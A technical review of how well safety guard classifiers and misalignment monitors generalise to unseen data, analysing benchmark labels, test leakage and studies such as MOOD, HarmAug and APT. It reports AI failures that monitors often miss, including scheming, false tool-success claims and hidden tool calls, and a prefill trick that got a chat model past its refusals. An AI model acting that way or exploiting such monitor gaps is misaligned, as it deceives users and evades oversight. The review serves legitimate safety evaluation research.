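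Oldfield and colleagues' evidence for a difference in policy is six short examples, hand-picked from near the start of the test sets. The datasets label all six harmless, but the probes flagged them. They include requests for bikini wallpapers and for a love story in which the girl dies. The researchers find these flags reasonable, but a probe that reacted to words about sex and death would flag the same prompts. The probe had more than 700 false positives across the two datasets, so we can't tell from six examples how many came from a stricter policy and how many from surface patterns.

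### Relabelling under the training policy

Relabelling would measure how much of the gap comes from policy. Annotators would take a random sample of the outside dataset and label it under the training policy, without seeing the original labels or the classifier's scores. Since the scores stay the same, the effect of the new labels is

AUPRC(training-policy labels) − AUPRC(original labels).

A stricter policy would also raise the base rate of harmful items and therefore AUPRC, so one should reweight both AUPRC values to a common base rate or compare AUROC as well. If harmful items are rare, annotators can label more of the high-scoring items and give each one less weight in the calculation.

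Relabelling only a classifier's false positives can overstate its recall. Oldfield and colleagues' percentages for ToxicChat imply that their probe caught 301 of 366 toxic prompts and flagged 377 prompts labelled harmless. Suppose half of those 377 are harmful under WildGuardMix's policy. Correcting their labels would raise precision from 44% to 72% and recall from 82% to 88%. But if 2% of the 4,340 unflagged prompts labelled harmless are also harmful under that policy, the true recall is 76%. Annotators who checked only flagged prompts would therefore conclude that recall had risen when it had fallen.

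In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) relabelled several benchmarks in this one-sided way. Their system has language models debate whether a response violates a written policy. When the system flagged an item that a benchmark labelled safe, three people reviewed it and changed its label if they all agreed with the system's reasoning. They changed 14.4% of the labels in a sample of ToxicChat and 14.7% in a sample of BeaverTails. These rates suggest that many labels would differ under another policy. However, the reviewers had read the system's arguments, and they did not look for harmful items it had missed.

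Some of those changes may also reflect ordinary disagreement between annotators. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) examined a BeaverTails file with 33,396 rows but only 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs. For 3,075 of these pairs, or 28%, different copies had conflicting safety labels. Since each pair has about three copies, at least about 9% of the labels disagreed with the majority label for their pair, even though the dataset has a single policy. A relabelling experiment therefore needs a control, in which annotators also relabel the sample under the outside dataset's own policy. Comparing the two new sets of labels would isolate the effect of the policy.

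*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a blind review of 84 responses on which an automated evaluator and a human labeller disagreed about whether a jailbreak had succeeded. New reviewers saw only the request and the response, and they reversed the human label in 18 cases. The review measured labelling errors under one policy. It also left out responses on which the evaluator and the labeller agreed, where both could have been wrong, so the corrections could only make the evaluator look more accurate.

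## Tests with newly written prompts and unforeseen kinds of failure

Carefully labelled public benchmarks make attractive training data, but they no longer test a classifier on unseen prompts once it has been trained on them. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, compared the training data of their own Polish safety classifier with six public benchmarks and found that it contained 899 of the 900 test items from one of them, PL-Guard. The classifier's F1 for unsafe content was 99.7% on PL-Guard and 56.2% on another benchmark that had no exact copies in the training data. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the leak, but the researchers had good reason to discard the PL-Guard score. Outsiders can rarely run such a check, and a search for exact copies misses reworded ones.

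Newly written test items can't have leaked, but they may still resemble the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a new item's source material may be in that data, or that its pattern may be so common there that a model can get it right without the intended reasoning. *LiveBench* (2024), a general benchmark that keeps adding questions, treats training on similar tasks as accepted practice. Such training matters more for a test of OOD generalisation, since a new prompt of a familiar kind is close to in-distribution. New items can also come from live traffic, as in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which takes test sets for six new threats from a working guardrail's traffic and keeps them separate from the training examples.

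### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compares ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. The public prompts came from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a set of ordinary requests to a chatbot. All the models were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts and the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

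The study suggests that some models may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. This is plausible. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) lists one of the two jailbreak collections among the training data for its own detector, which was not one of the ten. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training samples, some generated from seed prompts whose source it doesn't name.

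Qwen3Guard's drop is too large to be due to chance. With 145 prompts, an accuracy of 33.8% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Granite Guardian's drop of 6.5 points is within that margin, so the model may not have become less accurate.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts matters more. Of the public prompts, 800 are harmful and 500 are harmless, while the new ones include 135 harmful prompts and only 10 harmless ones. A model that flagged nothing would be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a 32-point drop due entirely to the mix. Because so few of the new prompts are harmless, accuracy on them is nearly the same as recall.

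The study also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts. From these figures we can work out recall to within a few points, depending on how many of the ten harmless new prompts the model got right. In per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
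| Nemotron-Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

Qwen3Guard's recall falls by more than 50 points, so its drop in accuracy reflects a real decline in detecting harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B loses 26 points of accuracy but almost no recall, because it caught few harmful prompts in either set. By recall, it generalises about as well as Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which the study recommends as the best generaliser. Llama Guard classified 97% of harmless prompts correctly and Granite Guardian only 66%, so Llama Guard's accuracy fell more on the new set, which has far fewer harmless prompts.

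In the study, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B misclassified half of the harmful prompts but allowed only 12.5% of them, so most of these errors seem to be outputs without a readable verdict. In 11.1% of cases, it responded to the request instead of judging it. One could still compute a score from the probabilities of the two verdict words in such cases, so measuring AUPRC might lead to a different assessment.

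### Harder prompts and debatable labels

The new prompts were probably harder. The study describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as less direct, and it acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that its author expected to succeed. But new prompts aren't always harder. An early version of GuardNet had an F1 of 0.87 on 50 prompts that its developers had generated with a language model, but only 0.67 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, so flagging all 200 as harmful would also give an F1 of 0.67.

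Some labels are also debatable. The categories that models should refuse include a question about which household chemicals never to mix and a bereaved customer's request for a late refund. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the labels may not match the guard models' policies. Many of these prompts would fit Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, so the model's recall depends on whether that label counts as unsafe.

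### Separating leakage from difficulty

New test items can lower scores even when nothing has leaked. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The models stayed in nearly the same order and the better ones tended to lose slightly less, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop. When the researchers chose only the easiest new images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

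Among the guard models, by contrast, the two with the highest accuracy on public prompts lost the most accuracy on the new ones, and Qwen3Guard fell behind several weaker models. This fits leakage of the public prompts into training data better than it fits the new prompts being uniformly harder. But it could also happen if the best models had learned to recognise openly harmful requests very well without training on the test prompts.

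*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) provides a better control, using 1,205 new problems commissioned to match GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems. People solved about as many new problems in 15 minutes (4.4) as old ones (4.1), and could barely tell the two sets apart. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both sets. Some later models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

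For guard models, the corresponding experiment would match new prompts to the public ones in topic, directness, length and share of harmless items, and label both sets under one policy. It would also need a reference classifier known to have trained on neither set. The effect of leakage would then be roughly

(old score − new score) for the suspect model − (old score − new score) for the reference classifier.

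The second difference estimates how much harder the new prompts are. The estimate assumes that difficulty affects both models equally, which is doubtful if one is already near a perfect score. Using AUROC, or AUPRC at a common base rate, would make the comparison independent of any threshold.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, gives a strict condition for such matching. If nothing has leaked, someone who reads only the text should do no better than chance at telling which set an item came from. Randomly dividing one pool of items before training meets this condition exactly, and a set commissioned to match an existing one, such as Zhang and colleagues' new problems, meets it approximately. Sets from different sources, such as the public and new prompts in the ten-model study, don't meet it. Braun also tried to detect leaks from models' internal activations but found no reliable sign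 of them, even in models deliberately trained on test items.

Researchers can also leak test data into training on purpose. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) trains models on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and keeps the other 659 for comparison. It also rewords the test questions without changing the numbers or answers, to separate memory of the wording from memory of the content. Doing the same with a guard model would show how much a known leak raises its AUPRC.

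### A restricted training set

Researchers can train new classifiers on data that leave out known kinds of failure, instead of searching for prompts that existing guard models have never seen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Classifiers for MOOD may use only a pretrained language model and MOOD's own training data, which comprise 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and a larger set of ordinary instructions.

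The test data cover seven kinds of failure left out of training:

- jailbreaks that succeed
- false claims about the use of tools, such as reporting success after an error
- tool calls hidden from the user
- insecure code
- scheming, where the chatbot's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim
- extreme flattery (sycophancy)
- attempts to control the user

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the data for the defining feature of each failure. It found the feature in at least 93% of the test conversations and at most 4% of the training conversations, except for "controlling", which it matched to 7.8% of the labelled training data. The researchers attribute most of these matches to errors by the checking model. Pretraining may still have included text about all seven failures, so "unseen" applies only to the later safety training.

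The basic monitor was a guard model trained on the labelled conversations. Feng and colleagues combined it with OOD detectors, which measure how unfamiliar a conversation is. One used perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. Another used the Mahalanobis distance,

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the vector of the guard model's activations for the conversation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations for safe training conversations. The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the detector's. They set λ as high as possible without lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and used no OOD data to choose it.

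### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

MOOD measures recall at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. One finds the threshold t that 1% of safe in-distribution conversations exceed, then measures the share of unsafe conversations above it:

P(s > t | safe, ID) = 0.01, recall = P(s > t | unsafe).

These are the results with Gemma 2 9B as the pretrained model, in per cent:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
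|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Mean of the seven OOD sets | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

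The guard model's recall was about 60 points lower on unforeseen failures than on familiar ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations but caught an even smaller share of those with insecure code or false claims about tools, so flagging at random at the same rate would have worked better. This is partly a matter of policy, because the model was never trained to count insecure code as unsafe. Its recall was highest on "controlling", though overlap with the training data may have contributed.

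The published averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* describes its average as a mean over OOD failures, but both sources' averages match the figures only if the in-distribution set is included. Without that set, adding both detectors raises the average by 8 points instead of 7.

Recall at a fixed FPR doesn't depend on the share of harmful items. The hypothetical classifier with an AUPRC gap of 0.19 detects 50% of harmful prompts at a 1% FPR on all three of its datasets, so its gap in recall is zero. AUPRC would be useless on the seven failure sets alone, because they contain only unsafe conversations. Adding MOOD's 2,160 safe test conversations to each set would fix that, but the share of unsafe conversations would then range from 21% for jailbreaks to about 50% for sycophancy.

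The measure also suits an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms. But it leaves out the rest of the curve, and about 22 safe conversations determine the threshold here. The guard model's published average rises from 33.7% at an FPR of 0.5% to 44.1% at 2%. Precision in deployment still depends on the base rate.

A more serious limitation is that MOOD counts false alarms only on familiar conversations, so a monitor that flagged everything unfamiliar would score 100%. Feng and colleagues therefore translated safe conversations into Swahili as a separate test. The guard model flagged none of them, but adding perplexity raised the share to 10.9% and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced the Mahalanobis version's rate to 7.6% and left recall about the same. However, developers can add such examples only for kinds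 of harmless novelty they have already found. MOOD also lacks safe counterparts to its failures, such as a chatbot honestly reporting a tool error. Average AUPRC does test that kind of distinction when the datasets include their own harmless items.

### Adding other failures to the training data

Feng and colleagues also tested whether training on some unforeseen failures helps with others. For each failure, they trained one guard model on the original data and the other six failures. They compared it with six separate models, each trained on one of those failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. With Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught more scheming (82% against 58%) and more hidden tool calls (41% against 24%), but fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%). The comparison favours the six models, because each was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations,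 so together they could flag up to 6%. The benefit of varied training data may therefore be somewhat larger than measured here, but even the model trained on the other six failures caught only 2% of the insecure code.

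## Trials of training methods meant to generalise better

Training on six kinds of failure helped the MOOD guard model catch some kinds it had not trained on, so more varied training data is an obvious remedy to try. Other trials changed what the model learns to predict, as LLaDA-Guard did, or adjusted the data and features of a probe. Fomin made seven attempts at adjusting a probe, and none raised accuracy by a full point.

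To judge such a method, we need an otherwise identical model trained without it and tested on the same outside data.

### More harmful prompts for a small model

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, set out to build a guard model small enough for a phone. They trained a 435M-parameter DeBERTa on WildGuardMix to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B. For each example, training minimised

L = (1 − λ) KL(p ‖ q) + λ BCE(q, c),

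where p and q are the large and small models' probabilities of harm and c is the dataset's label. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the small model's probabilities move away from the large one's. BCE, binary cross-entropy, grows as the small model gives the correct label a lower probability. They set λ to 0.5, so both terms counted equally.

Lee and colleagues expected a model trained this way to do poorly on new data because the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix vary too little. They asked Gemma 1.1 2B, a small chat model, to write more harmful prompts. It usually refused, so they started its reply with "I have an idea for a prompt:" and let it continue, which raised the success rate from 13% to 97%. They used each of 100,000 new prompts three times, with a refusal, with a harmful response and with no response, and labelled the results with Llama Guard 3.

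These are the AUPRC values, averaged over three training runs for the DeBERTa models:

| | WildGuardMix (ID) | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench responses | Mean of the three outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, no added data | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.684 | 0.881 | 0.784 |
| With random word changes | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.714 | 0.879 | 0.811 |
| With HarmAug | 0.827 | 0.879 | 0.755 | 0.884 | 0.840 |
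| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.813 | 0.887 | 0.482 | 0.900 | 0.756 |

The generalisation gap in average AUPRC falls from 0.050 to −0.013, mostly because AUPRC rises by 0.056 on the out-of-distribution sets. It drops by only 0.007 on WildGuardMix. The small model also ranks ToxicChat's prompts far better than the model that labelled its new training data.

However, the whole gain comes from the two datasets in which the model classifies prompts alone. In the other two it classifies responses, and AUPRC hardly changes on either, even though one of them, HarmBench, is an outside source. HarmAug may therefore have made the model better at judging prompts in general, including those from familiar sources. The WildGuardMix test items also have labels for the prompts alone, so scoring the model on those would help show whether it did.

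The results also depend on the generator. Lee and colleagues tried five other language models in place of Gemma. All five raised AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation, to between 0.855 and 0.874. On ToxicChat, four raised it by 0.02 to 0.03, less than half of Gemma's gain, and one lowered it.

Mean F1 on the outside sets rose only from 72.0% to 72.8%, so the better ranking did little to improve the model's classifications at the threshold used. An operator would have to choose a new threshold to benefit from it.

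### Synthetic data and written reasoning in Roblox Guard

In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) also generated training data, but for a particular policy. Their model, Roblox Guard 1.0, is an 8B Llama model for the games platform Roblox. They gave the Roblox policy to one language model, which wrote attacks on it. Three other models responded to the attacks, and further models labelled the responses. This produced 45% of the 384,233 training examples. The rest came from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, which each have their own categories.

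About two thirds of the examples included written reasoning. The developers also varied the order of the reasoning, the verdict and the category so that the model would not depend on one format. They then retrained the model, leaving out each of these components in turn.

The table gives mean F1 in per cent. The familiar tests are six test sets from the same sources as the public training data, except for the first Aegis dataset, which is closely related to one of those sources. The outside tests are OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat, XSTest and SafeRLHF.

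| Version | Familiar tests | Outside tests | Gap | Roblox's own test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.2 | 76.4 | 10.8 | 79.6 |
| Without synthetic data | 83.0 | 66.4 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| Without written reasoning | 85.4 | 76.0 | 9.4 | 82.3 |
| Without varied order | 86.1 | 75.7 | 10.4 | 80.7 |

Adding synthetic data raised F1 by 10 points on tests from outside the training sources, compared with 4 points on tests from those sources. About half of the 10-point gain comes from OpenAI Moderation, where F1 rose from 49.2% to 70.3%. Flagging every item in that dataset would give an F1 of 47%, so the model trained without synthetic data was barely useful on it. The full model still had the lowest F1 of the seven models compared on that dataset.

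The synthetic data may have helped for reasons other than variety. Removing it cut the training set by almost half, and no control used the same number of public examples. The version trained without it also gave no valid answers on HarmBench, so some of the benefit may have come from learning to produce a readable verdict.

Nandwana and colleagues call written reasoning critical for generalisation to other domains, but removing it lowers the out-of-distribution mean by only 0.4 points and the in-distribution mean by 1.8. Including HarmBench, where reasoning did help, increases the out-of-distribution drop to 1.1 points. This is much less than the 13 points that written reasons added on WildJailbreak in Alderete and colleagues' experiment with smaller models.

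The rise from 20.3% to 79.6% on Roblox's own test set is the largest in the study, but it isn't evidence of generalisation to a new policy, because the developers generated their synthetic data from the same policy. XSTest is also only loosely outside the training data, as it was for WildGuard. So is SafeRLHF, because many of the same researchers made both it and BeaverTails.

### Changing the policy during training

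A guard model can be given a policy in its instruction and still classify content by the policy it learned in training. This could be one reason new category descriptions helped Llama Guard so little. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by comparing five guard models with general chat models of the same families and sizes. Every model received the policy of the dataset it was tested on.

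The familiar dataset was Aegis 2.0. The unfamiliar one, FinancialRisk, covers eight risks for financial firms, such as giving partial investment advice or disclosing confidential information. The results are in per cent:

| Guard model | Guard's recall, Aegis 2.0 → FinancialRisk | Chat model's recall, Aegis 2.0 → FinancialRisk | F1 on FinancialRisk, guard / chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 67 → 58 | 98 → 98 | 58 / 54 |
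| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 → 55 | 90 → 83 | 65 / 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82 → 48 | 92 → 72 | 65 / 81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 81 → 63 | 90 → 79 | 70 / 80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 90 → 74 | 82 → 80 | 83 / 86 |

Recall is a better comparison than F1 here because F1 depends on the base rate, which is 54% in Aegis 2.0 but at most 39% in FinancialRisk. With a higher base rate in FinancialRisk, the 1B chat model could not have both 98% recall and 38% precision. Recall falls further for the guard model than for the chat model in all five pairs.

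Thresholds may explain some of the losses. ShieldGemma 2B made almost no false positives on FinancialRisk, so a lower threshold might have caught many more violations. Thresholds explain the results less well for Llama Guard 3 8B, which had the same precision as its chat model, about 80%, but caught 55% of violations, compared with the chat model's 83%. The comparison supports the claim that guard models overfit their training policies.

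Augmented Policy Training (APT) makes the policy itself vary during training. Liu and colleagues started with 24,096 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and added a second copy of each with a changed policy. They made two kinds of change:

- They deleted one to five categories at random and renumbered the others. An unsafe prompt always kept at least one category that it violated, so it stayed unsafe, but the number of the correct category could change.
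- They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a category, or add one, so that a safe prompt became unsafe. For example, a question about whether it is fine to eat any animal became a violation of a new category on the treatment of animals.

The second kind produced 7,752 examples. A model can't classify these correctly without using the policy, because the same prompts also appear in the training data labelled safe.

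These are the results in per cent for two small chat models. Do-Not-Answer is a set of 939 requests that chatbots should refuse, and its policy partly overlaps with the training policy.

| Model and training | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | Precision on FinancialRisk | Recall on FinancialRisk | F1 on FinancialRisk | Recall on Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 72 | 38 | 98 | 54 | 95 |
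| Llama 3.2 1B, Aegis 2.0 | 87 | 99 | 55 | 71 | 62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, APT | 87 | 90 | 78 | 83 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 82 | 93 | 72 | 81 | 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Aegis 2.0 | 87 | 97 | 61 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, APT | 87 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 57 |

APT raises the Llama model's F1 on FinancialRisk by 12 points without reducing its performance on Aegis 2.0. The 1B model then matches Granite Guardian 8B and beats Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, but only at classifying content as safe or unsafe. Its F1 for naming the violated category on FinancialRisk is 39%, compared with 53% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 62% for ShieldGemma 9B.

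The results for Gemma are weaker. On FinancialRisk, APT recovers most of the F1 that ordinary training loses, but Gemma does no better than it did before any safety training. On Do-Not-Answer, Gemma catches fewer harmful requests with APT than with ordinary training.

Some of Llama's gain could come from flagging prompts more readily. APT turns safe prompts into unsafe ones, which raises the unsafe share of the training data from 51% to 67%. Liu and colleagues ran a control with duplicated examples that had an F1 of only 67% on FinancialRisk, but it doesn't test this explanation because duplication leaves the unsafe share unchanged. More flagging is probably not the whole explanation, because recall on Aegis 2.0 did not rise, and deleting categories alone raised F1 on FinancialRisk from 71% to 77% without changing the unsafe share. AUPRC would help show how much of the gain comes from better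 ranking.

APT also trains the model only on policy changes that make safe prompts unsafe, with no examples of a new policy allowing a prompt that was previously unsafe. A shop that sells hunting rifles, for instance, would want a guard model that allows questions about guns. Most of the tests would not reveal this problem, because Do-Not-Answer and three other test sets contain only unsafe prompts.

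The developers used 800 other FinancialRisk items for validation, so the dataset was not entirely new to them. They don't mention doing the same with two other benchmarks, one on medical ethics and one based on regulations and company policies. APT raised the Llama model's recall from 94% to 99% on the first and from 60% to 77% on the second. Neither benchmark contains safe prompts, so we don't know how much false alarms increased.

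Adding real policies to the training data may help mainly with similar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from the training set of the PolicyGuardBench benchmark, and its 0.6B model's score on the test set rose from 64.8 to 70.3. The model improved only slightly on two other benchmarks.

### Learning only from harmless prompts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use no harmful training examples. They assume that harmless requests resemble one another and that harmful ones differ from them, so a detector of unusual text should catch even new kinds of attack. Their method, T3, scores a prompt by how much it differs from about 40,000 harmless prompts.

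Three language models first turn every prompt into a vector, with similar texts close together. The neighbourhood of a prompt is the smallest ball around it that contains its k nearest neighbours. For each of the three models, T3 computes four numbers:

- whether the new prompt lies in the neighbourhood of any harmless training prompt
- how many such neighbourhoods it lies in
- whether any harmless training prompt lies in the new prompt's own neighbourhood
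- what share of them do

A statistical model fitted to harmless prompts then converts the twelve numbers into a score for how unusual the prompt is.

In this work, "in-distribution" means safe and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means harmful, so there is no generalisation gap in the usual sense. Good "OOD" performance means separating harmful items from safe ones. In most tests, the safe items came from the same collections as the training data, such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the harmful items came from other datasets.

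Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on OffensEval, a collection of social media posts, by comparing the offensive posts with ordinary chatbot instructions. They left out OffensEval's harmless posts, so a detector that flagged everything written like a social media post would get a nearly perfect score. This design therefore can't distinguish a detector of harm from a detector of unfamiliar sources.

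T3's AUROC falls sharply when the harmful items look more like ordinary chatbot prompts. The table compares one of its two versions with PolyGuard, a conventional guard model:

| Harmful items | T3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.783 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.867 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.801 |

The other version of T3 does somewhat better on the last two, at 0.73 and 0.68, but still scores below PolyGuard. XSTest's unsafe prompts are mostly short questions, much like those people ask chatbots every day, so we would expect this pattern if T3 mainly detects unusual sources and styles.

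OR-Bench provides a fairer test, because both its harmless and its toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, slightly above the 0.931 of DuoGuard, another guard model, but T3 had the advantage of training on 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts for this test. On WildGuardMix, the researchers counted every jailbreak-style prompt as harmful, including the harmless ones, so a method could score higher by reacting to style.

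T3's scores also depend on which prompts are tested together, because a new prompt's neighbourhood is defined by the other prompts in the test batch. If a batch contains many similar harmful prompts, each one's neighbourhood is small and unlikely to include a harmless training prompt. With only the first two numbers, which don't depend on the batch, the main error rate rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. An operator who checks prompts one at a time might therefore get much worse results than those published.

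The error rate seems to be mislabelled. Ganguly and colleagues describe it as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. In a test with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%. That matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks, but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. The figure must therefore be the share of jailbreaks that T3 misses when it lets through 95% of safe prompts. The headline claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives appears to be about missed harmful prompts.

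AUPRC is reversed in the same way. On OR-Bench, several weak methods have an F1 of exactly 0.833, which is the score for labelling every item positive when 71% of items are positive. Safe prompts make up 71% of that test set, so "safe" must be the positive class. Random scoring would then give an AUPRC of about 0.71, and T3's 0.966 is not comparable with the AUPRC of a guard model that ranks harmful prompts first.

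### Retraining after the data have changed

An operator may also accept that a classifier will get worse as content changes, and update it when that happens. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors changes in wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, how much it flags and how much toxic content it misses. If any of these rises above its limit, the system makes a small update, retraining the classifier on 800 labelled examples from the new data. The selection favours toxic examples with low scores, harmless ones with high scores and uncertain cases.

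In the harder of two tests, a classifier trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, was applied to DynaHate, a set of hate speech and harmless text that people wrote to expose classifiers' weaknesses. The monitor for wording was at 0.28, below its limit of 0.30, but four other monitors reached their limits. The update raised the classifier's recall from 71% to 85%.

Much of this could come from the threshold. Xin and colleagues set the original threshold to give 85% recall on Jigsaw and kept it for the model without an update. For the updated model, they chose a new threshold on labelled DynaHate examples, again aiming for 85% recall. They did not include the old model with a new threshold as a control, though it could have reached about the same recall without retraining.

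The FPR also rose, from 63% to 71%, which we calculated from the published recall, accuracy and share of missed items. Balanced accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless items, rose by 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 1.1). The update therefore made the classifier flag more text but barely improved its ability to distinguish hate speech from harmless text.

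The second test used newer posts from Civil Comments, which also supplied the training data. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% and the FPR stayed at about 21%, so the update probably improved the classifier a little here. However, 800 randomly chosen examples, half toxic and half harmless, worked just as well as the selected ones when measured by macro F1.

Xin and colleagues don't report how the updated classifiers performed on the old data. Lee and colleagues checked this when they updated their HarmAug model to detect jailbreaks written in character codes. They mixed 25 such jailbreaks with WildGuardMix data during training. AUPRC on the jailbreaks rose from below 0.5 to above 0.9, and it stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix.

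### Which trials hold out the test source

| Trial | Use of the outside source before testing | Harmful and harmless outside items from the same source? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug | None in training, but probably some in choosing settings | Yes | AUPRC and F1 |
| Roblox Guard | None for OpenAI Moderation or ToxicChat; same policy for Roblox's own test set | Yes, except in SimpleSafetyTests | F1 |
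| APT | 800 FinancialRisk items for validation | Yes in FinancialRisk; several others have only harmful items | F1 and recall |
| T3 | Harmless items from the test's sources in training | Rarely | AUROC and an error rate at one threshold |
| DriftGuard | 800 items for retraining, others for the threshold | Yes | Recall, accuracy and macro F1 |

HarmAug is the only one of these trials that lets us calculate a generalisation gap in average AUPRC with harmful content as the positive class. However, Lee and colleagues used average AUPRC, apparently on the same four datasets they report, to decide whether to train on the large model's probabilities or its yes/no labels. This could make the out-of-distribution scores slightly too high.

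A stricter trial would use leave-one-dataset-out testing and would not use the held-out dataset to choose settings or the threshold. This would take little compute for a model with 435M parameters, and would test whether HarmAug still improves results on ToxicChat when the generator is not chosen for its performance there.

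## Evidence from classifiers in live use

Live traffic has no labels until someone reviews it, whereas every item in a public test set is labelled. Harm is also usually far rarer in live traffic than in benchmarks, and users and policies keep changing. An operator can review flagged items to measure what share of them are harmful, but it is much harder to find out how much harm the classifier missed.

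### Precision and recall at one harmful item in a thousand

Suppose a classifier catches 78% of harmful items at a 1% FPR, and one item in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million items, it catches 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 780/10,770, or about 7%. On a test set that is half harmful, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 99%.

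For half its flags to be correct, this classifier would need an FPR of about 0.08% at the same recall. Public benchmarks are too small to measure such a low rate. In the human-labelled part of ToxicChat, it would mean wrongly flagging two of the 2,491 harmless prompts.

A test with no false positives can therefore be weak evidence of how a classifier will perform in live use. Anthropic tested a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons on synthetic conversations. It detected 94.8% of the harmful ones with no false positives, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct, which is possible only if about 73% of the test conversations were harmful. If the test had 100 harmless conversations, a classifier with a true FPR of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If one in a thousand live conversations were harmful, that classifier's precision would be 3%.

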